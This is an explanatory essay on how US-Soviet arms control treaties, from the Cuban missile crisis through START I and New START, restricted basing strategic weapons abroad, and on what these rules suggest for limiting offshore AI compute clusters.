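# Bans on basing strategic weapons abroad and the problem of offshore AI compute

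## Why would a treaty limit where weapons or computers stand?

Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited how many weapons each side could have, but a few of their rules limited where the weapons could be. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, barred both countries from basing the long-range nuclear arms it covered outside their own territory. A limit on AI computers would raise the same question of location, because a firm that complies with a limit at home can build or rent the same machines in another country, as some firms already do in the Gulf states.

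The treaties call these weapons *strategic offensive arms*. The negotiators of START I never agreed on a definition of that phrase. Instead, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an American commentary in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, they listed the types they meant. These were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are based on land and fly more than 5,500 kilometres, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. A *launcher* is whatever fires the missile: a silo, a vehicle or a tube in a submarine. Launchers were convenient to count because a satellite can photograph a silo, but the photograph doesn't show what is inside. START I therefore counted a deployed launcher as holding a missile even after a crew had taken the missile out.

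*Basing* means permanently stationing a weapon at a site equipped for long-term operation, not making a port call or stopover. The *host state* is the country where the weapon is based, and the *home state* is the country that owns it.

### Missiles in Turkey, Italy and Cuba

In the late 1950s the United States had few missiles that could cross an ocean, and it offered its European allies shorter-range ones to station closer to the Soviet Union. NATO approved the plan unanimously, but most members then declined to take any missiles because they feared antagonising Moscow and, often, trouble with their own voters, according to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Only Italy and Turkey accepted. The October 1959 agreement with Turkey provided for fifteen Jupiter missiles, which Turkey would own, while the United States would own the nuclear warheads. The squadron at Çiğli air base became operational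 in March 1962, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023).

Later that year the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Much of the alarm on both sides came down to minutes. An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, and a missile from Cuba or Turkey covers its shorter path in a fraction of that. A government with only a few minutes to decide whether a radar signal is real has more reason to fire early, or to hand the decision to someone further down. (A submarine off the coast creates the same problem without any host state, so warning time was never an argument about foreign soil alone.)

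The settlement of the crisis was partly a bargain about location. According to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, in the US State Department's published records, Moscow promised to install no nuclear weapons in Cuba, while Washington promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to take the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Moscow and Washington never wrote the public part into a treaty, and neither host state negotiated it.

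In April 1963 the US Air Force dismantled the Jupiter missiles in Italy (code name Pot Pie I) and Turkey (Pot Pie II). The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that the Air Force's leaders did not know about the deal they were carrying out. The hosts were suspicious. According to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Turkey's defence minister warned that removal would hurt "confidence" in the United States, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor visiting Rome, reported that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed Washington and Moscow had made a deal over the missiles.

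Withdrawing the Jupiter missiles also had a military drawback. According to a January 1963 paper from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a Wilson Center collection, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, opposed withdrawal until it could happen without weakening the alliance's nuclear capability. The planners expected that replacing the Jupiters with Polaris missile submarines in the Mediterranean would leave some prime targets with less coverage, and a few with none, until they reassigned the remaining missiles.

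Criss's *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* argues that the affair damaged the trust of both hosts, Turkey and Cuba, in their protectors' future commitments, and that it ended the idea of putting American strategic missiles in more NATO countries. This damage to alliances is an argument for keeping such weapons at home. The missiles drew Turkey into a confrontation over Cuba, but removing them made Turkey feel less safe. A basing ban would keep future hosts from being drawn into a confrontation this way, but a government that wants the weapons as proof of its ally's commitment may not welcome the ban.

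### Holy Loch, Rota and the harbour at Cienfuegos

The submarines that replaced the Jupiter missiles still needed harbours. American missile submarines operated from Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain, where they could get supplies and repairs without crossing the Atlantic. This increased their *time on station*, the part of a patrol that a submarine spends within range of its targets instead of travelling. A base near the patrol area therefore provides some of the same benefit as extra submarines, but a treaty that limits only the number of submarines doesn't account for it.

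In September 1970 the Soviet Union seemed to be setting up something similar in Cuba. In *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba*, Kissinger (1970), by then President Nixon's national security adviser, told him that aerial photographs confirmed a probable submarine base in the bay of Cienfuegos. The evidence was a submarine tender (a ship that supplies and repairs submarines) beside four new mooring buoys, nets closing off the approach to the deep-water basin, two newly arrived special-purpose barges, and new barracks, a basketball court and a soccer field on an island in the bay.

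The two governments had reaffirmed the understanding of 1962 only weeks earlier. On 7 August, Kissinger had told the Soviet chargé d'affaires that Washington took it to exclude any offensive weapons from Cuban soil. It was unclear whether it covered a harbour for submarines, whose missiles would never leave the boats. Nixon wrote his reaction by hand on Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. He asked what the United States could do, covertly or overtly, to put missiles in Turkey or a submarine base in the Black Sea, "anything which will give us some trading stock". Seven years after Pot Pie II, he was thinking of a foreign deployment mainly as something to give up later.

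The tender left Cienfuegos on 10 October. Three days later, according to the Office of the Historian, the senior American diplomat U. Alexis Johnson described Moscow's acceptance that the 1962 agreement covered missile submarines as "a major gain". Kissinger told Nixon in another memorandum that the two sides appeared to have settled the matter without a public confrontation. In a later *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, assures Kissinger that the Soviet Union had no submarine base in Cuba, was not building one and did not intend to. But he would not accept the American list of excluded activities in the form Kissinger had given it, because it bound only one side.

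The tender then came back, and in late November Kissinger sent Nixon a further memorandum with a more careful estimate of how useful the harbour was. The ship could do maintenance and minor repairs but could not handle ballistic missiles. Cienfuegos had no equipment for handling them either, so the site offered less than American submarines had at Holy Loch. Even so, Soviet missile submarines that used it could raise their time on station by about 25 per cent. A tender could also give submarines virtually the same support at sea.

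In *Soviet Submarine Tenders in Cuban Waters*, Haig (1971) told Kissinger of the port calls that followed at Mariel, Casilda, Havana and, over Christmas, Cienfuegos again, and of the departure from the Caribbean on 3 January 1971. That May, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that a submarine and an auxiliary vessel would pay "a friendly visit" to Cuban ports to take on supplies and give the crews shore leave. The Office of the Historian reprints the announcement.

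It is hard to say how many friendly visits make a base. American reconnaissance in Cuba was very good throughout, and it picked up the buoys, nets and sports grounds within days. But the photographs could not show what mattered, which was the installation's purpose and how long it would stay. Host states make checking harder still. Under the first SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote means of checking, and not to hide things deliberately, but Cuba had made no such promise.

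### Which weapons count as strategic?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, opened in November 1969, and the delegations disagreed early on about which weapons to limit. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, Soviet negotiators wanted to count an American or Soviet weapon as strategic if it could reach the other side's territory. That definition would have covered American *forward-based systems*, chiefly short- and medium-range bombers on aircraft carriers or at bases in Europe, but not the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States. American negotiators wanted to limit only intercontinental weapons, which would have left their forward-based aircraft unrestricted.

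Each definition suited the side that proposed it. The Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, while the United States had promised to defend countries across two oceans and kept aircraft abroad to offset the Soviet missiles and bombers that threatened them. Accepting a limit on the aircraft but not the missiles would have meant trading away the allies' protection in a negotiation they weren't part of.

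The American definition prevailed. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, the SALT I accord on offensive arms, defined a land-based ICBM launcher by the range of its missile, which had to exceed the shortest distance between the two mainlands. FAS's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972) measures that distance from the northeastern edge of the American mainland to the northwestern edge of the Soviet one. *1979 SALT II* (1979), the text of the next treaty, puts it at 5,500 kilometres. A Jupiter missile in Turkey could hit Soviet territory, but it would never have counted because its range was shorter than the distance between the mainlands.

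American officials saw that limiting only intercontinental weapons would leave a gap. The CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) contains the minutes of a White House committee meeting on 8 December 1970, chaired by Kissinger, to decide how to answer the Soviet demand. "Their point is not a frivolous one," Kissinger told the others, and he asked them to suppose that the United States moved 200 F-111 bombers to Europe. The intercontinental totals would not change, but the threat to the Soviet Union would grow.

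He saw three ways to respond. Washington could hold its position. It could give a general assurance that it would not use these aircraft to get around an agreement, much like the non-circumvention clause that later appeared in SALT II. Or it could promise, as its delegation in Helsinki suggested, not to increase their numbers except in response to a Soviet increase. Everyone in the room rejected the delegation's suggestion, which, as Kissinger said, amounted to accepting a limit, but they did not decide how politely to refuse.

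Two of the objections had little to do with the Cold War as such. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that once Washington softened its stand, it would have to argue with the Russians over every carrier it sent into the Mediterranean, and ordinary movements would become treaty questions. The second objection was that most of the aircraft could be used for either conventional or nuclear missions. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, said that only about 100 of the several hundred aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons might be set aside for nuclear missions. Moorer replied that the rest could switch from conventional to nuclear in about an hour. So a limit on only the aircraft set aside for nuclear missions would be easy to evade, while a limit on every aircraft that could carry a nuclear bomb would cover a large part of the conventional air force.

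Submarine bases abroad came up again at the end of the talks. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers and the United States 44 with 710. On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, issued a unilateral statement that this difference "only partially compensates" for the imbalance in how the two fleets deployed. His government expected later talks to deal with "liquidating the American missile submarine bases outside the United States". It would accept a combined limit of 50 submarines and 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies, enough for the existing American fleet plus nine allied boats with 144 launchers. It also claimed the right to add boats of its own if the allies exceeded the numbers they already had or were building.

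Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, answered on 24 May that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions two days later, on the day of signature. The two sides did not really disagree about the underlying facts. Although the United States refused to let the Soviet Union count the advantage of American forward bases, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the same month, defends the larger Soviet number partly on the ground that those bases still gave the United States greater missile coverage from the sea.

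The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* notes that the demand to count forward-based systems returned in the SALT II talks. Moscow dropped it at the Vladivostok summit of November 1974, where the two sides agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. A paper in the Reagan Library counts this among the significant Soviet concessions. Soviet negotiators tried again during START I, but FAS reports that the United States refused and the treaty put no constraint on forward-based aircraft. Whether a weapon could reach the other side from where it was based never became the test for counting it. START I's basing ban applied to weapons the treaty already listed.

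### From launchers to chips

*AI compute* is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. *Training* produces a model by having the chips process an enormous quantity of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers network them into a *cluster* that can work on one task. *Running* a model, or inference, means using the trained model to answer questions or carry out work. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, and copies can run in many places at once. The trained model is a file that its owner can send to another country over a cable.

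A cluster usually involves several parties. The *operator* runs it, and a *tenant* rents capacity on it, often from another country. The building and the chips may each have a different owner. Turkey and the United States divided responsibility for each Jupiter missile at the point where the warhead met the missile. This was cumbersome, but it involved only two governments and the division was visible. With a cluster, the host state, the operator's home state and the tenant's home state can be three different countries, and the tenant can change when a contract ends. *Offshore compute* here means capacity that a firm owns, operates or rents outside its home state.

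Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster of 10,000 chips that are each half as fast as an H100 counts as 5,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate, because the ratio between two chips varies with the kind of calculation and with how fast they can move data. Arms control has used similar counting conventions before. Under START I, as FAS points out, a "warhead" was a unit of account rather than a physical object, and the number that the treaty attributed to a missile could differ from the number on board.

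A location-based AI limit would make a cluster's legality, or how it is counted, depend on the country where its chips are. It might forbid the parties to place clusters above a certain size outside their own territory, or allow such clusters only in host states that accept inspection. As of October 2026, no binding international agreement contains such a limit. Individual governments instead use national law, chiefly export controls, to decide where their own companies' chips may go.

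Some of the reasons for the missile rules apply to compute better than others. Warning time matters much less, because a model in Abu Dhabi can serve a user in California with a delay of a fraction of a second, and moving chips closer to a rival gives no advantage comparable to moving a missile from Kansas to Turkey. The counting problem applies almost as much as it did to missiles and bombers. If a treaty caps only the compute on a country's own soil, the clusters its firms rent abroad go uncounted, which is the same problem that F-111s based in Europe posed. Inspectors would again need the consent of a host state that may not have signed the treaty. A host could also find, as Turkey did, that larger powers were bargaining over an installation it had come to value.

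Moorer's complaint about aircraft with two uses may be the closest parallel to AI compute. Many of the chips that train a model can also run one, or do ordinary scientific or commercial work, so a limit on training alone would depend on knowing what a cluster is being used for at any given time. The hardware is in one respect easier to watch than Soviet tenders were, because a data centre full of chips draws a great deal of power and stays in one place. But a tenant who loses access in one country can move the job to a cluster in another, and aerial reconnaissance would not detect the move.

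## What did SALT II and START I forbid outside national territory?

A single sentence in START I bans basing strategic weapons abroad. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, contains no such ban. Writers sometimes attribute the START I ban to SALT II, an understandable mistake because several SALT II articles happen to rule out particular foreign deployments.

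The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosts the full text of SALT II under the title *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The phrase "national territory" appears in Article XVI, but that article is about announcing test launches in advance. A party did not have to announce a single launch from a test range or missile field if the missile would stay over its own territory.

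SALT II also has a long annex of agreed statements, in which the two governments recorded how they understood the articles. START I put much of its basing rule in a similar annex. The closest equivalent in SALT II is a statement on Article VII. It names the four sites where the parties tested ICBMs, all on their own territory, and requires each party to notify the other of the location of any new test site, but it doesn't require the new site to be on national territory. The annex skips from Article IX to Article XV, so Article XII, on circumventing the treaty through other states, has no agreed statement.

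### What SALT II had instead

Article III of SALT II limited each side to 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. On the day of signature the United States declared 2,283 of these and the Soviet Union 2,504. They counted toward the ceiling wherever they were based. A B-52 in England would have counted just as one in North Dakota did, so neither side could gain extra strategic weapons by moving them to an ally's country. The ceiling did not cover the F-111, so Kissinger's worry about 200 F-111s in Europe remained.

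In Article IV of SALT II, each party promised not to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers (silos) and not to relocate existing ones. Any silo in a foreign country would have to be either new or moved, so the two promises effectively banned foreign silos, although neither mentions foreign countries. This method depends on silos being fixed in place. A data centre is about as hard to move as a silo, but the chips inside it can be flown elsewhere, so a freeze on buildings would restrict computing less effectively.

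Article IX of SALT II banned ballistic missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on any vessel except a submarine, missile launchers on the seabed, and nuclear weapons in orbit. These bans applied at home as well as abroad. The seabed clause also covered the beds of inland waters, so the United States could not have put a launcher at the bottom of Lake Michigan. The ban on orbital weapons covered *fractional orbital missiles*, which enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The Soviet Union had eighteen launchers for these missiles at its Tyura-Tam test range. The treaty required it to dismantle twelve and let it convert the other six for missile tests.

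It is easiest to see what all this stopped by taking one host country. Suppose that SALT II had been in force in 1980, and leave aside the understanding of 1962. The Soviet Union's options in Cuba would have looked like this:

- An ICBM in a silo was out, for the reasons just given. Moscow could not have built a launcher for a shorter-range missile and adapted it later either, because Article IV also barred converting other land-based launchers into ICBM launchers.
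- An ICBM on a truck was out until the end of 1981. A protocol attached to the treaty banned all mobile ICBM launchers until then. Afterwards they would have counted under the ceiling, unless the parties agreed to keep the ban, and no clause would have kept them at home. (Mobile launchers for the heaviest ICBMs had a ban of their own in Article IX.)
- A harbour for missile submarines was allowed. The treaty counted the launch tubes and left the choice of port alone.
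- Heavy bombers were allowed too, within the ceiling.
- Medium-range ballistic missiles were allowed in any number. This includes the kinds that Moscow shipped to Cuba in 1962, whose range fell short of 5,500 kilometres.

So the treaty would have allowed the two Soviet projects in Cuba that had caused the most trouble. It would also have allowed the base at Holy Loch and anything like the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. In practice, this freedom mattered more to the United States, which had allies near the Soviet Union and was already basing weapons abroad.

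For Western Europe the most important restriction was in the protocol, which barred both sides from deploying land-based or sea-based cruise missiles (in effect, small pilotless aircraft) with a range above 600 kilometres until 31 December 1981. The ban applied regardless of location, but the American ground-launched version could not cross an ocean, so the United States had little reason to station it anywhere except on allied soil. For this weapon, the protocol would therefore have worked as a temporary ban on foreign basing. It would have expired before the missiles reached Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to accept them, and the first arrived in late 1983.

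A statement that Brezhnev handed to Carter two days before the signing may also have limited foreign basing. It concerned the Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire. The Soviet Union insisted that the bomber was medium-range, and the treaty did not count it. Brezhnev promised not to extend its range so that it could strike American territory, and added that his government did not intend to give it this capability "in any other manner, including by in-flight refueling". Basing the Backfire in Cuba would have given it this capability without changing the aircraft. Neither leader mentioned Cuba, but Carter replied that the United States considered the commitments essential to the treaty's obligations, and an American lawyer could have made a good case that basing the bomber there would break them.

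### Circumvention "through any other state or states"

Article XII is the SALT II provision that comes closest to mentioning foreign territory. In it, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Because the treaty leaves so much unrestricted, it is hard to decide what counts as circumvention.

On a narrow reading, a party breaks Article XII only if it uses another state to evade a limit in the treaty. If the United States had reached its ceiling and given its surplus missiles to an ally while keeping control of them, it would have circumvented Article III. Basing a B-52 in England would not have broken Article XII, because the aircraft still counted toward the American total and no article restricted where it could be based.

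A broader reading of the clause would also cover weapons that the treaty did not limit but that could serve the same purpose as those it did. For example, two hundred F-111s within range of Soviet cities could replace many heavy bombers. The words "in any other manner" give this reading some support, but the negotiating history counts against it. The two sides had argued about forward-based aircraft since 1969 and then signed a treaty that did not limit them, so it would be odd if a general clause near the end limited them after all. No agreed statement settled the point, so it would have gone to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of the two governments that could discuss complaints about compliance but had no power to rule on them.

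SALT II never entered into force, so this question never had to be resolved. Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never returned to the treaty. For some years both governments said they would observe the limits as long as the other did, until Reagan ended that policy in 1986. All the restrictions described so far therefore rested on political restraint.

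The drafters could have written an express ban. Article IX of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had already forbidden the two countries to deploy missile defences outside their national territory or transfer them to other states.

### What Moscow asked for in 1975

A draft of SALT II dated 13 November 1975 gives an idea of what the Soviet Union had wanted on this subject. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains the draft and an American cover note. Brackets mark the disputed words, and a small number shows which side proposed them.

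The freeze on silos caused little dispute, since by then the two sides agreed on its substance and were arguing over single words, such as whether to call the launchers "land-based". The freeze would have done more than any other rule to keep ICBMs out of third countries, but apparently no one treated it as a rule about third countries.

Two other articles are entirely in Soviet brackets. Article XIII, on circumvention, is a broader version of what became Article XII. It would have barred each party from actions that could lead to the agreement being weakened or circumvented through third states. Under that wording, Moscow could have objected to more F-111s in Britain for weakening the agreement, without naming a limit that Washington had evaded. The 1979 treaty omits both "weakened" and "could lead to".

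Article XIV barred both parties from giving strategic offensive arms to other states or helping them develop such arms, and it specifically mentioned components, technical descriptions and blueprints. SALT II has no such article.

Vladimir Semenov, who still led the Soviet delegation, attached a further request to Article XIII: that the United States declare it would not build up, and would take steps to reduce, nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory because of where they were based. This request moved the old Soviet demand about forward-based systems from the treaty text into a side statement. A week later, Semenov announced that the Soviet Union would raise these systems, along with nuclear weapons in third countries, in the next round of talks. U. Alexis Johnson, by then the chief American negotiator, replied on 11 September that the United States did not accept either subject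 as part of the agenda.

The American cover note proposes deleting both articles and postponing the two issues. Four years later, the Soviet Union had a narrower promise against circumvention and no ban on transfers.

America's NATO allies had good reasons to want this outcome. Britain's missile submarines carried American missiles, and a ban on sharing components and blueprints would have threatened their upkeep and replacement. In START I, the two sides later promised not to transfer strategic arms to third states, but they exempted existing cooperation, which covered Britain's Trident missiles. Allies without nuclear weapons of their own were probably more worried about Semenov's side statement, in which he asked Washington to reduce the number of aircraft that defended them.

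### The ban in START I

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Article V, paragraph 28 forbids both countries to keep a permanent base outside their own national territory for strategic arms that are "subject to the limitations of this Treaty". The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* is an annotated copy of the text.

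Under the quoted wording, the ban covered ICBMs, SLBMs, their launchers and the heavy bombers the treaty names: the American B-52, B-1 and B-2 and the Soviet Tu-95 and Tu-160. It also covered spare missiles in storage, because the treaty limited those too. The F-111 and the Backfire were still not on the list.

The Eighth Agreed Statement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, addresses what counts as basing. Part (a) allows a party to base its strategic arms only within its national territory, at permanent bases specified in the treaty and equipped for long-term operation. The statement also allows submarines to visit foreign ports and bombers to stay abroad temporarily.

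The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a US government commentary, explains that to count as specified, a base had to appear in the Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's shared database of weapons and sites, or in a later update to it. The agreed statements were as binding as the treaty's articles.

If a treaty only forbids bases abroad, an accuser has to show that a foreign site is a base. This was difficult at Cienfuegos, where the evidence was buoys, barracks and a soccer field. START I instead required every strategic weapon to belong to a base on a list. A missile submarine that spent most of its time in port at Cienfuegos would have broken this rule even if the harbour had no barracks, because the harbour was not on the list and could not be added to it. The parties could still disagree about how long a visit could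 last before it counted as basing, but they no longer had to establish first whether the site was a base. A register of data centres could do something similar for AI compute, although a tenant's work is not tied to one site in the way that a submarine is tied to its base.

START I also had many rules about location inside each country. Road-mobile ICBMs had to be based in a *restricted area* of at most five square kilometres, within a deployment area of at most 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greece. Deployed silos could exist only at declared ICBM bases. Spare missiles could be kept only at certain kinds of facility, and a spare submarine missile aboard a tender counted as being at the base where the treaty listed the tender. No transit could last more than 30 days.

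Without Paragraph 28, a party could have followed all of these rules at a base in an ally's country by putting that base on the list. START I also kept SALT II's bans covering the seabed, surface ships and orbit, and tightened some of them, for example by banning launchers tethered to the seabed as well as those that rest on it.

The new rule most obviously affected the base at Holy Loch. The two governments dealt with it in letters dated the same day as the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty*, another part of the American commentary, the letters were not legally binding. The United States made a political commitment to end missile submarine operations there, and the Soviet Union made one not to establish similar facilities. The U.S. Navy left in 1992, more than two years before START I entered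 into force.

Semenov asked for an end to such bases in May 1972, but the United States took nineteen years to agree. By then it needed them less, because Trident missiles had a much longer range than the Polaris missiles that first went to Scotland. A submarine carrying Tridents could be within range of its targets soon after leaving an American port.

### Guam and the meaning of national territory

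A ban on basing weapons outside national territory needs an agreed definition of that territory. The commentary on the agreed statements in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists defines US national territory as the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. All of these places are under American sovereignty. Leased land did not count, however much control the lease gave the tenant. The commentary does not name Guantánamo Bay, where the United States has complete jurisdiction under a lease but recognises Cuba's ultimate sovereignty.

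The commentary is an American document, and one side's definition does not bind the other. The evidence on Guam is better, because both governments signed a statement about it. The Eighteenth Agreed Statement records that no heavy bombers were permanently based at Andersen Air Force Base on Guam when the parties signed the treaty, and that the treaty's database therefore did not list it as a bomber base. If the United States ever based bombers there permanently, all the relevant rules would apply, so it would have to list the base, accept inspections and notify Moscow of visiting bombers. Allowing for such a base only makes sense if Guam was national territory, because otherwise paragraph 28 would have forbidden it.

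According to the commentary, the Guam statement changed no one's rights and was included "only for emphasis". The Soviet side might have wanted the emphasis because American heavy bombers periodically operated from Andersen, and the Soviet Union had no right to inspect the base unless bombers were permanently based there. The statement put on record that this exemption would end if the visits turned into basing.

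Guam also shows that the ban had little to do with distance. The island is much nearer to Vladivostok than to California, and a bomber there is better placed to attack the Soviet Far East than one in Louisiana. Alaska comes within a hundred kilometres of Russian soil. START I would have allowed a permanent bomber base on Guam or in Alaska but forbidden one in New Zealand. A distance limit would have done more to keep weapons far from the other side's cities and give it more warning, but a territorial rule is easier to apply, and it confined the weapons to places where one of the two parties was sovereign and could let inspectors in.

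The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, before START I took effect, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, notes that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all joined the treaty through a protocol. If Russia had been the only successor, its missiles in Kazakhstan would have become foreign-based weapons. The protocol, which the four states and the United States signed in Lisbon in May 1992, avoided this by interpreting the Soviet Union's "national territory" as the combined territory of the four.

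### After New START

START I entered into force on 5 December 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009. Its replacement, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. Article IV, paragraph 11, of New START kept the ban on basing the arms covered by the treaty outside a party's national territory. It also moved the exceptions for submarine visits and temporary bomber stays into the article itself. No express ban was in force during the fourteen months between the two treaties.

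In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, the most its terms allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which the United States called legally invalid, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer covered the numerical ceilings but not the basing clause, so even if both sides had kept to the ceilings, each would have been free to put the permitted weapons in an ally's country.

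The general ban on basing strategic arms abroad no longer binds the United States or Russia, but older treaties still cover particular places. Both countries are still parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans them from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The 1990 treaty on German unification bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany.

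In Latin America and the Caribbean, the main obligation falls on the host countries. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) bars countries in the region from hosting anyone's nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both ratified a protocol promising not to contribute to a violation. Cuba, which had no say in the 1962 agreement that ended the missile crisis, ratified the treaty in 2002.

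## Which foreign deployments did the treaties still allow?

START I banned permanent bases abroad, but it allowed both countries to send strategic weapons overseas for shorter periods and the United States to keep selling missiles to Britain. Most of these exceptions are in the agreed statements annexed to the treaty. They mattered mainly to the United States, which had many more allies that could offer harbours and airfields.

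### Submarines in foreign ports

The Eighth Agreed Statement, which interprets the basing ban, preserves each party's rights under international law to sail submarines and fly aircraft past or over other countries. It also preserves the right of submarines to visit ports in countries other than the two parties. According to the American commentary archived by the Federation of American Scientists, the right to visit ports extends to submarines that carry ballistic missiles. The statement does not limit how long a visit may last or require notice of it. Both navies had an interest in this freedom because reporting every voyage would have revealed the positions of submarines, which depend on staying hidden.

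A long series of visits was hard to tell from a base. American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch in Scotland for almost 30 years. According to another part of the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the United States held that this was not basing, because the submarines had permanent bases at home and only operated from Scotland for extended periods. The Soviet Union disagreed, but it could have used the same argument to operate a submarine from Cienfuegos for months at a time, as long as the submarine's listed base was near Murmansk.

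The two governments settled the dispute without deciding who was right. In late 1990 they negotiated two letters, which James Baker, the US secretary of state, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, the Soviet foreign minister, signed on the same day as the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991) reproduces both. Baker repeated that the United States did not regard its operations at Holy Loch as basing, but he promised to withdraw the missile submarines within five months of the treaty's entry into force and to make no similar arrangement in future. Bessmertnykh accepted this and replied that the Soviet Union had no such arrangement and would not make one. Both men also stated that their countries based no strategic arms abroad. The letters therefore ruled out arrangements like the one at Holy Loch without defining a base.

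Washington gave up little by making the promise, because American officials had already decided to leave Holy Loch for reasons unrelated to arms control. The newer Ohio-class submarines did not need a tender overseas. Hansard (1991), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains the 5 February announcement that the US Navy was retiring its Poseidon missile submarines early and would no longer need the Scottish facility by the end of the year. It is hard to know whether Moscow would have obtained the promise if the navy had still needed the harbour.

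The letters were also only political commitments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, a country can enforce a legal commitment under international law, but can make only "an appropriate political response" if the other side breaks a political one.

A dispute like the one over Holy Loch could arise if an AI developer registers all its own clusters at home but uses a rented cluster abroad for most of the year.

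### Bombers on temporary duty

Part (b) of the same agreed statement allowed a party to station heavy bombers abroad temporarily "for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". The American commentary gives conventional operations against a third state as an example. Such operations mattered in 1991 because B-52s had bombed Iraqi forces that winter from Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and from airfields in England, Spain and Saudi Arabia. In a December 1990 letter about conventional cruise missiles, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Baker had written more generally that "we cannot permit the START Treaty to limit our conventional capabilities."

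In exchange for this freedom, each side had to tell the other about longer or larger deployments:

- **The 30-day rule.** If heavy bombers stayed abroad for more than 30 days, their government had to inform the other one through diplomatic channels before the 30 days were up.
- **The 48-hour rule.** If more than 30 heavy bombers were abroad at once, their government had to inform the other one within 48 hours.

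Suppose the United States had sent 20 bombers to Spain for 40 days. Twenty was too few to trigger the 48-hour rule, so Washington could have waited until day 30 to inform Moscow. The bombers could then have stayed for the last ten days, because the United States did not need Moscow's permission and the agreed statement set no maximum stay.

Suppose Washington had sent 35 bombers for a week. The stay would have been too short for the 30-day rule to apply, but because there were more than 30 bombers, Washington would have had to inform Moscow within 48 hours. Without the 48-hour rule, Moscow might have received no official notice of a force large enough to cause alarm in a crisis.

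A group of 30 bombers that stayed for 30 days would have triggered neither rule. The American commentary refers to "continuous" days, so a government could also have argued that the count restarted if its bombers went home on day 29 and returned a week later.

The threshold of 30 bombers was also a larger share of the Soviet fleet than of the American one. The treaty's data for September 1990 listed 574 American heavy bombers and 162 Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union could have sent almost a fifth of its bombers abroad without an early notice, and the United States only about a twentieth. This advantage was mostly theoretical, because Moscow had few places to send them.

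New START still allowed temporary deployments but moved the notices from diplomatic channels into the treaty's formal notification system. Under the rules, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, a notice normally had to give a location's name and coordinates. For bombers moving outside national territory, it gave only a region from a fixed list, such as Northern Europe or East Asia. Moscow might have learned from a notice that B-52s had gone to Southern Europe, but not whether they were in Spain or Italy. This vagueness probably suited host governments that did not want to advertise the visit. If a notice was unclear, the country that received it could send a query, which the other country had to answer.

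The same number of bombers also made up a larger share of the permitted force by then. START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, while New START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, allowed 700. Thirty bombers were less than 2 per cent of the START I limit but more than 4 per cent of the New START limit.

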